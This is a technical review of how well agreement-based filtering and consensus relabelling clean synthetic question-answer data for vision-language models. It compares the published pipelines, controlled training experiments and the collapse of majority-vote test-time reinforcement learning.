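| StoryVideoQA, Wu and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash | three approvals, then a majority for the label | 60% | people review 12,805 candidates |
| EG-VQA, Huang and colleagues | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash | both score at least 25 of 30; people settle splits | not given | people audit 1,000 kept items and remove 44 |
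| VidCapQA, Lin and colleagues | existing benchmarks | three VLMs | answer first, then judge the key on difficult items | not given | none reported |
| SciKnowEval, Zhai and Chen | existing dataset | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 | keep, correct or remove, depending on both judgments | 95% of training items | people agree with 99.3% of sampled answers |

### What a 93% agreement rate can mean

SynthVision's 93% could be the share of candidate records on which the two models' answers matched, the share that one model approved after seeing the other's label, or the agreement on a sample of the finished set. If the filter started with one record for each of the 119,000 images and dropped the disagreements, 93% would leave about 110,700 records. That fits the totals, but it may be a coincidence.

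None of these readings would establish the labels' precision. When two equally accurate models match on 93% of yes-or-no questions, the precision of the matching labels is 100% if each model is 96.5% accurate, 93% if each is 90% accurate, and 82% if each is 80% accurate. Someone without medical training could not tell these cases apart by looking at the records.

### What a filter throws away

StoryVideoQA offers the best evidence on this point, because people reviewed both the candidates that the filter kept and those it discarded. They judged 10,336 of the 12,805 candidates correct. The filter kept 7,686 candidates, of which people judged 6,927 correct. The same counts are available for each type of video.

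| | Sitcoms | Drama series | Films | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before filtering | 85.5% | 86.9% | 68.4% | 80.7% |
| Keep rate | 61.1% | 56.2% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Label precision after filtering | 91.3% | 93.4% | 85.9% | 90.1% |
| Recall of correct labels | 65.2% | 60.4% | 77.2% | 67.0% |
| Correct items among those discarded | 76% | 79% | 40% | 67% |

The filter removed 69% of the faulty items, but two thirds of the items it discarded were correct. It kept the smallest share of questions about drama series, which had the most accurate labels, and the largest share of questions about films, which had the least accurate labels. Using the keep rate to measure the labeller's accuracy would therefore rank the three types of video in reverse order.

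Losing correct items matters little if the pipeline can easily replace them, and generating one took about 22 seconds, compared with more than two minutes by hand. The loss matters more if the discarded questions differ from the rest, for example because they are harder. The labeller made more mistakes on films, but the filter did not discard a larger share of the correct labels about them. The comparison between types of video therefore shows no sign that the filter favours easy material, although it could still do so within each type.

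The filter processed 605,000 candidates in all and again kept 60%. If precision was the same as in the sample, about 36,000 of the 363,000 questions in the finished dataset are faulty.

### Majority voting against unanimity

An earlier version of the StoryVideoQA pipeline required unanimous agreement on the answer. The new version requires only a majority, after all three reviewers have approved the item. Wu and colleagues found that this change raised recall from 54.2% to 67.0% and lowered precision from 91.1% to 90.1%.

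If both results come from the 12,805 reviewed candidates, as the matching figures for the majority rule suggest, the change added about 1,540 items, of which about 1,330 (86%) were correct. That accuracy is lower than for the items that passed the stricter rule but higher than for the unfiltered candidates. The change makes sense for a team that wants a large dataset, but about 200 more faulty questions may be too many for a team that wants to publish a test set.

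Each step of the filter raised precision. Keeping only the items that the reviewers approved raised it from 80.7% to 86.2%, and comparing their chosen answers with the label raised it to 90.1%. For films, the two steps raised precision from 68.4% to 77.7% and then to 85.9%. Asking reviewers to choose an answer therefore exposed many faults that the same reviewers had missed when asked to approve the item, even though their prompt included the proposed answer.

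These gains depend on the script, because the labeller and all three reviewers use the same one and none of them receives the video as input. A mistake in the script would therefore affect all their outputs. People reduced this risk by checking the alignment of the scripts collected online and removing passages that did not match the released version. One of the reviewers is also the model that wrote the questions, which makes shared errors more likely.

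The human review is itself somewhat uncertain. In a separate comparison on 2,000 items, accuracy rose from 49.5% to 62.3% with the addition of a supervisor model that deletes faulty questions and warns the labeller about similar past mistakes. The larger sample from the same improved pipeline was 80.7% correct before the reviewers filtered it. The 18-point gap suggests that the samples differed in difficulty or that people applied different standards. The improvement within one reviewed sample is therefore more reliable than the exact figure of 90%.

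### When other models do the audit

Liu and colleagues used two stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check WildSci's labels on 1,000 questions. All eight answers had matched the label on 500 of these questions, and only a majority had matched on the other 500.

| | All eight answers match the label | Only a majority match |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro gives the label's answer | 96.0% | 80.2% |
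| Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the label's answer | 95.0% | 78.6% |
| Both Gemini models agree with each other | 94.0% | 80.6% |
| Both agree on an answer other than the label | about 1% | about 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro rates the question clear and answerable | 96.6% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro rates the question difficult or very difficult | 40.8% | 59.0% |

The result suggests that unanimous votes select better labels. But the audit is another test of agreement between models, so it can't catch mistakes that Gemini shares with Qwen and Mistral, and the 96% and 80% figures are not estimates of label precision.

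Difficulty also explains part of the gap. The unanimous group has fewer hard questions, so Gemini would match that group's labels more often even if the labels in both groups were equally accurate. The labels that look most likely to be wrong are those where both Gemini models prefer the same other answer. These make up about 9% of the majority group and 1% of the unanimous group. But the two models come from the same family, so some of these disagreements may be errors the models share.

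Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 70.6% of the questions on which no answer won a majority as difficult or very difficult, compared with 40.8% of the questions with unanimous answers. A pipeline that keeps only unanimous items would therefore lose a large share of its hard questions. Some of those should be removed anyway, since the same model rated 28.8% of the questions without a majority as unanswerable.

In a fourth group of questions, most answers agreed with one another but contradicted the label. Gemini rated 87.4% of these questions clear and answerable, nearly the same share as in the group where the majority supported the label, so badly written questions explain few of the conflicts. The labeller had access to the article and the voters did not, so the label may reflect a finding that was unavailable to the voters. It may also be wrong, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Consensus relabelling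 would replace every label in this group, but Liu and colleagues keep the group separate so that users can decide how to treat it.

StoryVideoQA shows more directly how an audit by models can miss faults that people see. Wu and colleagues tested 13 video models on the 7,686 items that passed the filter and again on the 6,927 that people had also approved. No model's score changed by more than 0.8 percentage points, which they take as a sign that the automatically filtered set is of high quality.

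However, the two sets share 90% of their items, so the scores could not differ much. The scores were also close because VideoLLaMA3 gave the stored answer to most of the items that people had rejected. It scored 79.35% on the full set and 80.09% on the approved part, which implies a match rate of about 73% on the 759 rejected items, compared with 20% for guessing among five options. People may have rejected some items for faults other than a wrong answer, such as a question that needs outside knowledge, but an audit that compared labels with this model's answers would still have passed most of the rejected items.

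### When people do the audit

After filtering EG-VQA, Huang and colleagues had people check 1,000 items against the original videos. They found that 932 were valid, corrected minor faults in 24, and removed 44. If the rest of the dataset is similar, about 480 of the remaining 10,900 items should also be removed.

The 4.4% rate of invalid items describes the whole pipeline, not the agreement filter alone, because people had already settled every item on which the two models disagreed. If people had settled half of the dataset without mistakes, all the invalid items would be among those that both models accepted, and the rate there would be 8.8%. If they had settled only a tenth without mistakes, the rate would be 4.9%. The audit would have to report results separately for the items that both models accepted to show how well the filter worked.

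An audit of kept items also cannot measure recall. EG-VQA, for example, drops an item when both models reject it, and no person reviews it afterward.

The auditors saw the reference answer while they judged it. In another part of the study, three annotators answered 200 of the test questions without seeing the reference, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded their answers. On average, 57% matched the reference fully, about 29% matched it partly, and about 15% were wrong. This doesn't mean that 15% of the references are wrong, since people overlook things in videos and an open question can have several good answers. But for most of the 95.6% of items that survived the audit, people only approved the written answer, which is a weaker test than reaching the same answer independently.

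DeepSeek-V3.2 works only with text, so at least one of the two evaluators must have relied on the event descriptions instead of the video. People corrected those descriptions before any questions existed, and their corrections may therefore have improved the labels as much as the filter did. The published figures don't separate the two effects.

### Correcting an answer key by consensus

The SciKnowEval audit used consensus relabelling. Zhai and Chen changed the answer key when GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 agreed that another option was correct. When both models found no correct option but derived the same answer, Zhai and Chen replaced the option marked as correct with that answer. They removed items on which the two models' judgments were inconsistent.

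| | Items | Unchanged | Key changed | Option rewritten | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, training | 720 | 524 | 26 | 64 | 106 |
| Physics, test | 80 | 50 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| Other subjects, training | 3,181 | 3,104 | 2 | 4 | 71 |
| Other subjects, test | 354 | 351 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The changes are concentrated in physics, so a faulty answer key is a more plausible explanation than a general tendency of the two models to overrule the key. The original release also had malformed options and questions without a valid answer. The 64 rewritten physics items in the training set are the best supported changes, because two models that derive an answer from scratch rarely agree by accident, though both could use the same wrong formula.

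Across all subjects, the audit changed or removed 7.6% of test items and 7.0% of training items. In physics, it affected 30 of the 80 test questions, and 27% of training items needed correction or removal. Zhai and Chen write that the audit affected the test set far less than the training set, but this is true only if the test rate for all subjects is compared with the training rate for physics.

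Nineteen of those 30 questions were removed from the test because the two models disagreed, which does not show that they were faulty, since some may just have been hard. After the audit, the trained models scored highest in physics. With one training method, a model with 4 billion parameters scored about 95% in physics and 81% or less in every other subject. Removing the disputed questions may have contributed to this, though physics could have been the easiest subject anyway.

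People who checked a random sample of the curated answers agreed with 99.3% of them. This is reassuring about the dataset as a whole but provides little evidence that the corrections are right. Only 96 of the 3,724 remaining training items (2.6%) have a new answer. If the sample had the same mix, up to 27% of its new answers could be wrong and people would still agree with 99.3% overall. A useful test of consensus relabelling would sample only the changed items and have people solve them without seeing the old or new answer.

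### Saving questions that models find hard

Lin and colleagues tried to avoid removing difficult questions along with faulty ones. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Two language models try to answer each question without the video. If either succeeds, the question is dropped, because it may not require the video.
2. Three VLMs (Doubao-Seed 2.0 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus) answer with the video. A question stays if at least two match the key. It goes if all three give the same other answer, on the suspicion that the key is wrong.
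3. For the remaining questions, the same three VLMs see the key and judge whether it is correct. A question stays if at least two approve.

If two models guessed independently among four options in the text-only step, at least one would be right 44% of the time, so the pipeline would discard almost half of the questions that require the video. The loss would be smaller if the models tended to guess the same option, but it could not fall below 25%. Repeating the test with the options in a different order would keep many of these questions.

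The other two steps handle scattered wrong answers well. If three models each give a different wrong answer, they provide no evidence for any alternative to the key, so it makes sense to give the question another chance rather than drop it, as a plain majority filter would have.

The VidCapQA pipeline assumes the answer key is wrong whenever all three models' answers conflict with it. If a video showed a three-legged dog and all three models counted four legs, the pipeline would discard a question whose key was correct. Degtiarev and colleagues left such conflicts to human reviewers. The VidCapQA pipeline removes them all, including any that would reveal a mistake the three models share, so another model that makes the same mistake will score higher on the test than it should.

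The last step is a much easier test for the questions that reach it, because the models that mostly failed to find the answer now only have to approve it. If each of the three models independently missed 75% of wrong keys, roughly the rate at which Jain and colleagues' judges missed invalid feedback, at least two would approve 84% of them. The real rate for video questions may be quite different. The step matters because Lin and colleagues aimed to draw 35% of their 1,000 final questions from this group. Human checks of these 350 or so questions would show whether the procedure keeps valid hard questions or lets wrong keys back in.

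### Better scores after training

Several teams also cite the performance of models trained on their data. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MHPR and raised its average accuracy from 79.3% to 81.4%, but the same pipeline produced the test set. If the three answering models share an error, the same wrong answer can appear in both the training and test sets, and learning it will raise the score. A model can also score higher by learning the expected form of the answers.

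In the MHPR results, the trained model, the original and InternVL3-8B all scored exactly 96.92% on questions about the function of objects and exactly 90.66% on questions about social relationships. All three may have failed on the same few questions, either because they share a weakness or because the answer key is wrong. The identical scores could also be a coincidence, and checking this would require the models' individual answers.

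Results on video benchmarks that the pipeline did not produce are more convincing. After training on EG-VQA, the same base model's accuracy rose from 72.7% to 78.7% on NExT-GQA and from 60.4% to 64.8% on ReXTime. Huang and colleagues removed from ReXTime all videos that had appeared in training. The labels evidently taught the model something useful, but the training also rewarded it for locating evidence in the video, so the improvement cannot be credited to the filter.

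The gains for WildSci are just as hard to attribute. Training on the unanimous questions raised a small model's average on three public science benchmarks from 24.5% to 31.8%, but a mixture that included questions whose labels most voters had rejected reached 31.0%. More examples on the right subjects can improve a model even when some of their labels are wrong. Part of the early improvement also came from learning the multiple-choice format, although accuracy kept rising after the model had learned it.

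## Controlled tests of the filter

To find out whether a filter improves training, researchers need to train one model on filtered labels and another on unfiltered ones, keeping everything else the same. The two training sets should be the same size, so that the effect of cleaner labels isn't mixed with the effect of having fewer of them. The unfiltered set should be a random sample of the same candidates, which shows what would happen if the pipeline dropped items without checking them. The test questions should come from a gold set that the checkers did not help choose. If the checkers also approved the test questions, most of the questions they get wrong will be missing from the test, and the harm from their mistakes will be harder to notice.

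Most published pipelines lack such a comparison. Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, ran one that meets all three conditions.

### Yes-or-no pairs and three judges

Qi and Wang wanted to improve a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, by training it on questions it gets wrong. A program turned existing annotations of photographs into pairs of yes-or-no questions. The two questions in a pair differ in one detail, such as whether the picture shows exactly one toilet or exactly six, and have opposite answers. A model scores only if it answers both correctly, so it can't score by always saying yes. The pairs cover colours, positions, counts, negated statements and whether an object is present.

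They ran the model on about 2.6 million pairs and collected those where it contradicted at least one stored label. In the larger of two rounds, these made up 22.2% of the pairs. This method also collects pairs with wrong labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the model answers 90% of the questions correctly whether or not the label is correct. It will contradict 90 of the wrong labels by answering correctly, and 90 of the 900 correct labels by answering incorrectly. Half of the apparent failures are then due to wrong labels, even though only 10% of all the labels are wrong.

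To remove these faults, Qi and Wang used a committee of three judges: Claude Sonnet 5, Seed2.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each judge saw the picture and one question at a time and answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain", without seeing the stored label or Qwen's answer. The committee kept a pair only if at least two judges gave the labelled answer to each of its questions. Of 45,430 failures, it kept 33.1%, contradicted a label in 57.8% and reached no clear answer in 9.0%. It kept 72.5% of pairs drawn regardless of whether the model had failed.

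The labels in this experiment came from annotations, not from a VLM. A typical error is an object that the annotators missed, and the judges are not especially likely to miss the same object. A VLM's wrong labels would probably match the judges' mistakes more often, so this committee had an easier task than the checker in a fully automatic pipeline.

### What people found before and after filtering

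One of the two authors inspected 100 failures before filtering, 20 of each type.

| Author's verdict | Pairs | Committee kept | Committee rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels correct, model wrong | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| Wrong label | 37 | 1 | 36 |
| Ambiguous | 18 | 4 | 14 |
| All | 100 | 35 | 65 |

The committee rejected nearly all the wrong labels and raised the share of clearly correct pairs from 45% to 86%. It also discarded a third of the real model errors, the examples the training was meant to use. In 12 of those 15 cases, a majority of the judges contradicted a correct label. Shared difficulty is therefore a problem even when the labels don't come from a model, because the checkers often get the same questions wrong as the model being trained.

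Qi and Wang had used these 100 pairs to calibrate the committee. An earlier version with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the third judge kept 32 of the 45 model errors, and 80% of the pairs it kept were model errors. A filter tends to do better on the examples its designers worked with than on new ones, so Qi and Wang don't treat the result as an independent test. The sample is also small, so with 30 clearly correct pairs out of 35, the true share could plausibly be between about 71% and 94%.

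The same author later checked 100 pairs from the filtered training set. Each pair has two target answers, and each answer is a yes or no followed by a fact, such as that there is one toilet, not six. Of the 200 answers, 176 were correct and 10 (5%) were factually wrong. The author was unsure about 12 and found the question ambiguous for two. Five of the wrong answers were about counts, which the program had taken from captions. If the rest of the training set is similar, about 1,200 of its 24,000 answers are wrong, even though a majority of the judges approved the labels.

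### Training with and without the committee

Qi and Wang then trained one version of Qwen3-VL-8B on 12,000 pairs that the committee had approved and another on 12,000 failures drawn from the same pool without the committee. Both sets had equal numbers of each question type. Both versions also trained on the same 12,000 general examples, meant to preserve the model's other abilities. A control version trained only on the general examples.

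For the gold set, an author answered questions from the pictures without seeing the stored labels or any model's answers. The questions came from all generated pairs, whether or not the model had failed them. Removing unclear questions left 747 pairs. The table shows the percentage of these pairs that each version answered correctly, averaged over five training runs with the committee and three without it. The control had one run.

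| Question type | Before training | General examples only | With committee | Without committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object presence | 95.9 | 95.9 | 96.6 | 90.0 |
| Colour | 88.0 | 88.7 | 90.3 | 81.6 |
| Position | 66.7 | 60.7 | 96.8 | 96.2 |
| Count | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 98.7 |
| Negation | 88.7 | 83.3 | 79.7 | 37.8 |
| All | 87.4 | 85.3 | 92.4 | 80.8 |

Training with the filter improved the model by 5.0 points, while training without it made the model worse by 6.6. The difference of 11.6 points (interval 9.3 to 14.0) is unlikely to be due to chance.

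Most of the committee's benefit came on negation, which accounts for about 8.4 of the 11.6 points. The large improvement on positions was almost the same without the committee. The share of wrong labels does not explain this difference, because the first audit found wrong labels in eight of the 20 position pairs and only five of the 20 negation pairs. The wrong position labels evidently did little harm in training, but something in the unfiltered negation pairs did much more.

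Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the damage. The two trained versions scored within 0.7 points of each other on four public benchmarks that Qi and Wang used during development. The filtered version answered 82.8% correctly on failures held out from training, and the unfiltered version 76.0%, but the committee had approved all those test questions, which favours the filtered version because it was trained on the committee's choices.

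Another version trained on 12,000 approved pairs drawn regardless of whether the model had failed them. It scored 92.0% on the gold set, so concentrating on failures added little. The comparison lacks a version trained on random pairs that the committee had not filtered. Such pairs contain fewer wrong labels than the failures do. The author disagreed with the stored label in 16.6% of the gold-set candidates whose questions the author could answer, while 37% of the audited failures had a wrong label. A filter would therefore probably help less on random pairs, but measuring the difference would require training the missing version.

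The comparison also cannot separate the effect of removing wrong labels from the effect of changing the mix of questions. Researchers could separate them by training another version on the unfiltered questions after people had corrected the labels.

### How correct labels can teach a shortcut

The filtered version still lost nine points on negation because of how the questions were selected. If a picture shows a dog, the answer to "Is there a dog?" is yes and the answer to "Is there no dog?" is no. If it shows no zebra, the answers to the same questions about a zebra are reversed. In the filtered training set, 2,254 negation pairs were about something present in the picture and only 146 were about something absent. A model could therefore get 94% of these pairs right without using the picture, by answering yes to every plain question and no to every negated one.

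Half of the gold set's negation pairs concern something absent. The filtered version's accuracy on these fell from 88.0% to 65.9%, while its accuracy on pairs about something present rose from 89.3% to 93.6%. The unfiltered version was right on only 4.0% of the pairs about absent things. Part of the filtered version's drop may come from the general examples, since the version trained on those alone scored 78.7%.

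The version trained on random approved pairs offers further evidence that the mix of questions matters. Nearly a quarter of its 2,400 negation pairs asked whether an absent object existed, and its accuracy on such questions stayed at 96.0%. Only eight pairs asked about an absent object's position, and its accuracy on questions of that type fell from 72.0% to 16.0%.

Many counting pairs could also be solved from grammar alone. The program used the singular only when asking about a count of one, so answering yes to singular questions and no to plural ones solved 78.7% of the held-out counting pairs. When Qi and Wang replaced the pictures with black images, the filtered version still answered 76.6% of those pairs correctly.

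Training also affected questions containing words that were absent from the training pairs. None of the 24,000 training questions contained "under", but on a separate set of photographs showing one object under another, the filtered version answered 26.4% of the pairs correctly, compared with 84.5% before training. It usually answered yes when asked whether the object was under the other one, but often also answered yes when asked whether it was on top. When given a choice of captions, it picked the right one for every such photograph, so it could still recognise the arrangement.

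An agreement filter judges each label separately, so it cannot detect patterns like these, however accurate its checkers are. Training a simple classifier on the questions without the pictures can reveal them. Qi and Wang's classifier answered 93.7% of the held-out negation pairs correctly but only 50.0% of those in the gold set. The held-out failures gave a misleading result because they contained the same imbalance as the training set, which allowed the filtered version to answer 88.9% of their negation pairs correctly.

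### Recovering the question from the answer

Some filters test agreement within one model. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Refinement of Vision-Language Models with Triangular Consistency*, had LLaVA-1.5, an older open VLM, write questions and answers for a million pictures. The same model then answered each question again, and separately tried to reconstruct the question from the picture and the answer. The filter scored each item by

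consistency = √(similarity of the two questions × similarity of the two answers).

If the two questions have a similarity of 0.9 and the two answers 0.4, the score is 0.6. Deng and colleagues kept the most consistent 20% of each type of item and trained the original model on these and its usual data. They also tried other selections. The averages below cover the seven benchmarks with scores out of 100.

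| Added data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.5 |
| All items | 61.3 |
| Least consistent 20% | 61.4 |
| Most consistent 50% | 61.8 |
| Most consistent 20% | 62.3 |
| Most consistent 5% | 61.8 |

Training on the least consistent fifth produced half as much improvement as training on the most consistent fifth, which means that much of the gain came from training on more material of this kind. The two fifths contain equal amounts of data, but comparing them probably overstates the filter's benefit, because a pipeline without a filter would not select only the least consistent items. A random fifth would be a fairer comparison, but the experiment does not include one.

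The full set is an imperfect substitute because it is five times as large and seems to leave out detailed captions. Removing long captions from the most consistent fifth lowered its average to 61.6, only 0.3 points above the full set's. Two of the seven benchmarks account for about four fifths of the gap between the most and least consistent items.

The filter looked more effective when GPT-4o scored the items than when people did. GPT-4o gave the kept items a score of 85.3 and the discarded ones 59.9, while people gave them 89.0 and 83.0. The human study used only 100 items, so its six-point gap could be due to chance. A team that relied on GPT-4o alone would have concluded that the discarded items were much worse than people judged them to be.

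Reconstructing the question can expose an answer that does not fit it, but gives little protection against the model's perceptual errors. If the model miscounts a three-legged dog's legs as four, it can still recover both the question about the legs and the answer "four".

### A small gain from checking medical questions

MedVLSynther, the pipeline behind the medical dataset MedSynVQA, uses a checker that is given the proposed answer. In *Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs*, the researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on 5,000 questions with or without this check and tested them on six existing medical benchmarks.

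| Model | Before training | Unchecked questions | Checked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 49.1 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| 7 billion parameters | 53.5 | 57.3 | 57.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the questions. The check added 1.1 points for the smaller model and 0.2 for the larger one, which did slightly worse on four of the six benchmarks. Even the 1.1-point gain may be partly due to chance. When the researchers doubled the number of checked questions from 5,000 to 10,000, the smaller model's average fell by 0.8 points, although more data of the same quality should not normally make a model worse.

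The effect may have been small partly because much of the filtering improved the style of the questions without making their answers more accurate. The first stage of the check covered the most serious faults, such as having more than one correct option, contradicting the picture or being medically invalid. It removed only 3% of 23,635 candidates. The next stages removed 43% of the rest by awarding and subtracting points, many of them for concise wording, options of similar form and plausible wrong options.

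The experiments also tested whether the checker should differ from the labeller. With GLM-4.5V as the labeller, using Qwen2.5-VL-72B instead of GLM-4.5V as the checker raised the smaller model's average by 1.3 points but lowered the larger model's by 0.5. This is weak support for the paper's conclusion that a different checker makes the filter more robust.

### Measuring the degree of disagreement

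An agreement filter treats all disagreements alike, but a checker may find one answer slightly surprising and another almost impossible. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured this difference with cross-model perplexity. The checker reads the question and the labeller's answer, and the method uses the probability p that it assigned to each token of the answer:

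cross-model perplexity = exp(−average of ln p).

If the checker gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 50% and 2%, the answer's perplexity is 10. If it gives both tokens 90%, the perplexity is 1.1. Reading an answer takes the checker less compute than writing its own, and developers can set the perplexity threshold to keep as many labels as they need.

Gorbett and Jana tested this on text questions with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how well each method distinguished wrong answers from correct ones. It uses the same scale that Tan and colleagues used for their detectors, where guessing scores 50%. The figures are averages over pairs of models whose accuracies differed by more than five points.

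| Method | Multiple choice (MMLU) | Trivia with a source text | Trivia without a source text | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 74.9% | 67.9% | 76.1% | 62.3% |
| Checker answers afresh | 75.6% | 78.2% | 78.9% | 89.8% |
| Checker judges the shown answer | 51.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% | 60.3% |

Having the checker answer each question itself, without seeing the label, worked best on all four sets, by a wide margin in mathematics. Filtering by perplexity worked almost as well on multiple-choice questions and took less computation. When the checker was shown the label and asked whether it was right, it did barely better than guessing on three of the four sets, which is another reason to hide the label from it. Larger models may be better judges than the ones tested.

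Like simple agreement, perplexity misses errors that the checker shares. For one pair of models with nearly equal accuracy on trivia, perplexity scored 42%, worse than guessing. It can also penalise a correct answer because its wording is unexpected. Gorbett and Jana suggest using perplexity to select training data, but their main experiments test how well it detects errors, not whether training on the remaining answers produces a better model.

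Disagreement is especially informative when models copy text from an image, because there is one correct transcription and many possible wrong ones. *Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) scores transcriptions by how much the outputs of several vision-language models differ. For exact text, the method starts by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one output into another. "Total 48.50" and "Total 43.50" differ in one of 11 characters, so they are 91% similar. This suits long pages, but a threshold that tolerates small differences could let through a wrong amount on an invoice.

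Zhang and colleagues compared the method with a VLM judge on 1,000 document pages that people had scored for accuracy. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100 only when both are perfect. When the same model served as either a second transcriber or a judge, comparing transcriptions achieved an overall F1 score of 48 to 51, while judging achieved 36 to 40.

Comparing transcriptions worked better than judging them for identifying the worst pages with all three models tested. For nearly perfect pages, however, GPT-4o scored 72 as a judge and 57 as a second transcriber, and the largest Qwen model also did better as a judge. The judge might therefore be the better choice for a pipeline meant to keep only excellent transcriptions, despite the judge's lower overall score.

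In a related test, Zhang and colleagues used agreement to combine several transcriptions. Combining three random samples from one model gave an average gain of 2.1%, so some transcription errors are random. They did not train a model on the selected text in these experiments either.

### Rewarding agreement during training

Agreement can also serve as a reward instead of a filter. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way in a method called ConsistRoll. A vision-language model answers the same question about a picture and a rotated copy, in cases where rotation does not change the correct answer. ConsistRoll rewards each correct answer and adds a bonus only if both answers are correct and agree.

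A simple calculation shows why that condition matters. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p on each version of the picture, independently. The chance that its two answers agree is p² + (1 − p)². At p = 30%, they agree 58% of the time. If p rose to 50%, they would agree only 50% of the time, but if it fell to 10%, they would agree 82% of the time. A reward for agreement alone would therefore push the model towards being consistently wrong. The chance that both answers are correct is p², which rises only when the model becomes more accurate.

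With this bonus, Zou and colleagues raised the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on mathematics and logic benchmarks to 52.8%, compared with 50.6% for the same kind of training without it. The 3-billion-parameter version gained only 0.4 points. Both the ordinary reward and the bonus require the correct answer to every training question, which a pipeline that relies on pseudo-labels lacks.

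## Training on a model's own majority answer

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) does without correct answers by using the model's own majority vote in their place. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *TTRL* (2025). Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward. Normally, a program works out the reward by comparing each answer with an answer key. TTRL instead repeats these steps:

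1. The model answers a question many times, typically 64, with some randomness.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most frequent one as the pseudo-label.
3. Each response earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The training algorithm makes the rewarded responses more likely and the others less likely.
5. The updated model answers more questions, and later the same ones again, which produces new pseudo-labels.

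This amounts to consensus relabelling repeated throughout training, with the same model generating the labels, checking them and training on them. The method is called "test-time" because the model often trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers.

Training a model on its own majority answer can make it much more accurate. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a result from the original experiments on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The majority answer among 64 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 66.4% of the time before training and 85.2% afterwards. Single answers from the trained model were also right more often than the original majority answers, which had been its starting labels.

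### One question with a wrong favourite

*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the method can go wrong. A model answers a question 32 times. Eighteen responses share one wrong answer, ten are correct, and four give other wrong answers. The 18 responses that agree earn a reward of 1, and the rest, including the correct ones, earn 0.

Most of these studies use a training algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which converts each reward into an advantage:

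advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

where the average and standard deviation cover all responses to the same question. Here the average is 0.56 and the standard deviation 0.50. Each of the 18 wrong responses has an advantage of +0.88, so it becomes more likely. The other 14 have an advantage of −1.13, and the correct ones become less likely along with the rest.

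In a simplified model of training, each update multiplies an answer's probability by exp(0.2 × advantage) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

| Updates | Favourite wrong answer | Correct answer | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 31% | 13% |
| 1 | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| 3 | 82% | 13% | 5% |
| 5 | 94% | 5% | 2% |

After five updates, only one or two of the 32 responses would be correct, and the correct answer would almost never win the vote. If the 18 matching responses had been right, accuracy would have risen from 56% to 94% by the same calculation. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that, for a single question, majority rewards push the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes the process as a race between the leading answers.

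The most frequent answer is often wrong on hard questions. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) examined 9,218 problems on which no more than six of eight attempts by Qwen3-4B agreed. On 28% of them, no answer reached half the votes. On the rest, the most frequent answer was right only 69% of the time. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Liao, Röhrich and colleagues found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. Their easiest problems came from MATH-500, followed by those from two American school competitions, the AMC and the harder AIME.

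### How training runs collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat and colleagues expected majority-vote rewards to remain useful as long as the vote was more accurate than single answers. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), which summarizes their results, this stopped being true after prolonged training. The model's reward kept rising while its true accuracy fell, and in the extreme case it gave the same answer to every problem.

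*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives examples from such a model, Qwen2.5-3B after 846 training steps on science questions. The model correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. All its responses agreed, so they all earned the full reward.

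Not every run collapses. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues trained five small models on six benchmarks. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which rewards a model for matching its own majority answer, raised accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations, lowered it in four and collapsed in three. Among the runs that did not collapse, the largest drop was from 39.5% to 10.9%, when Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. A related method that rewards the model's certainty instead of the majority answer collapsed in 11 combinations.

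Two of the three TTRL collapses happened on AIME 2025, with models that had answered less than 1% of its questions correctly before training. Wang and colleagues' method, which makes smaller updates when the majority is weak, matched or beat all three methods they compared it with in 24 of the 30 combinations, but it collapsed in the same two AIME runs. Making smaller updates helps when a different sample of answers might have changed the vote, but it doesn't protect against an error that the model makes confidently.

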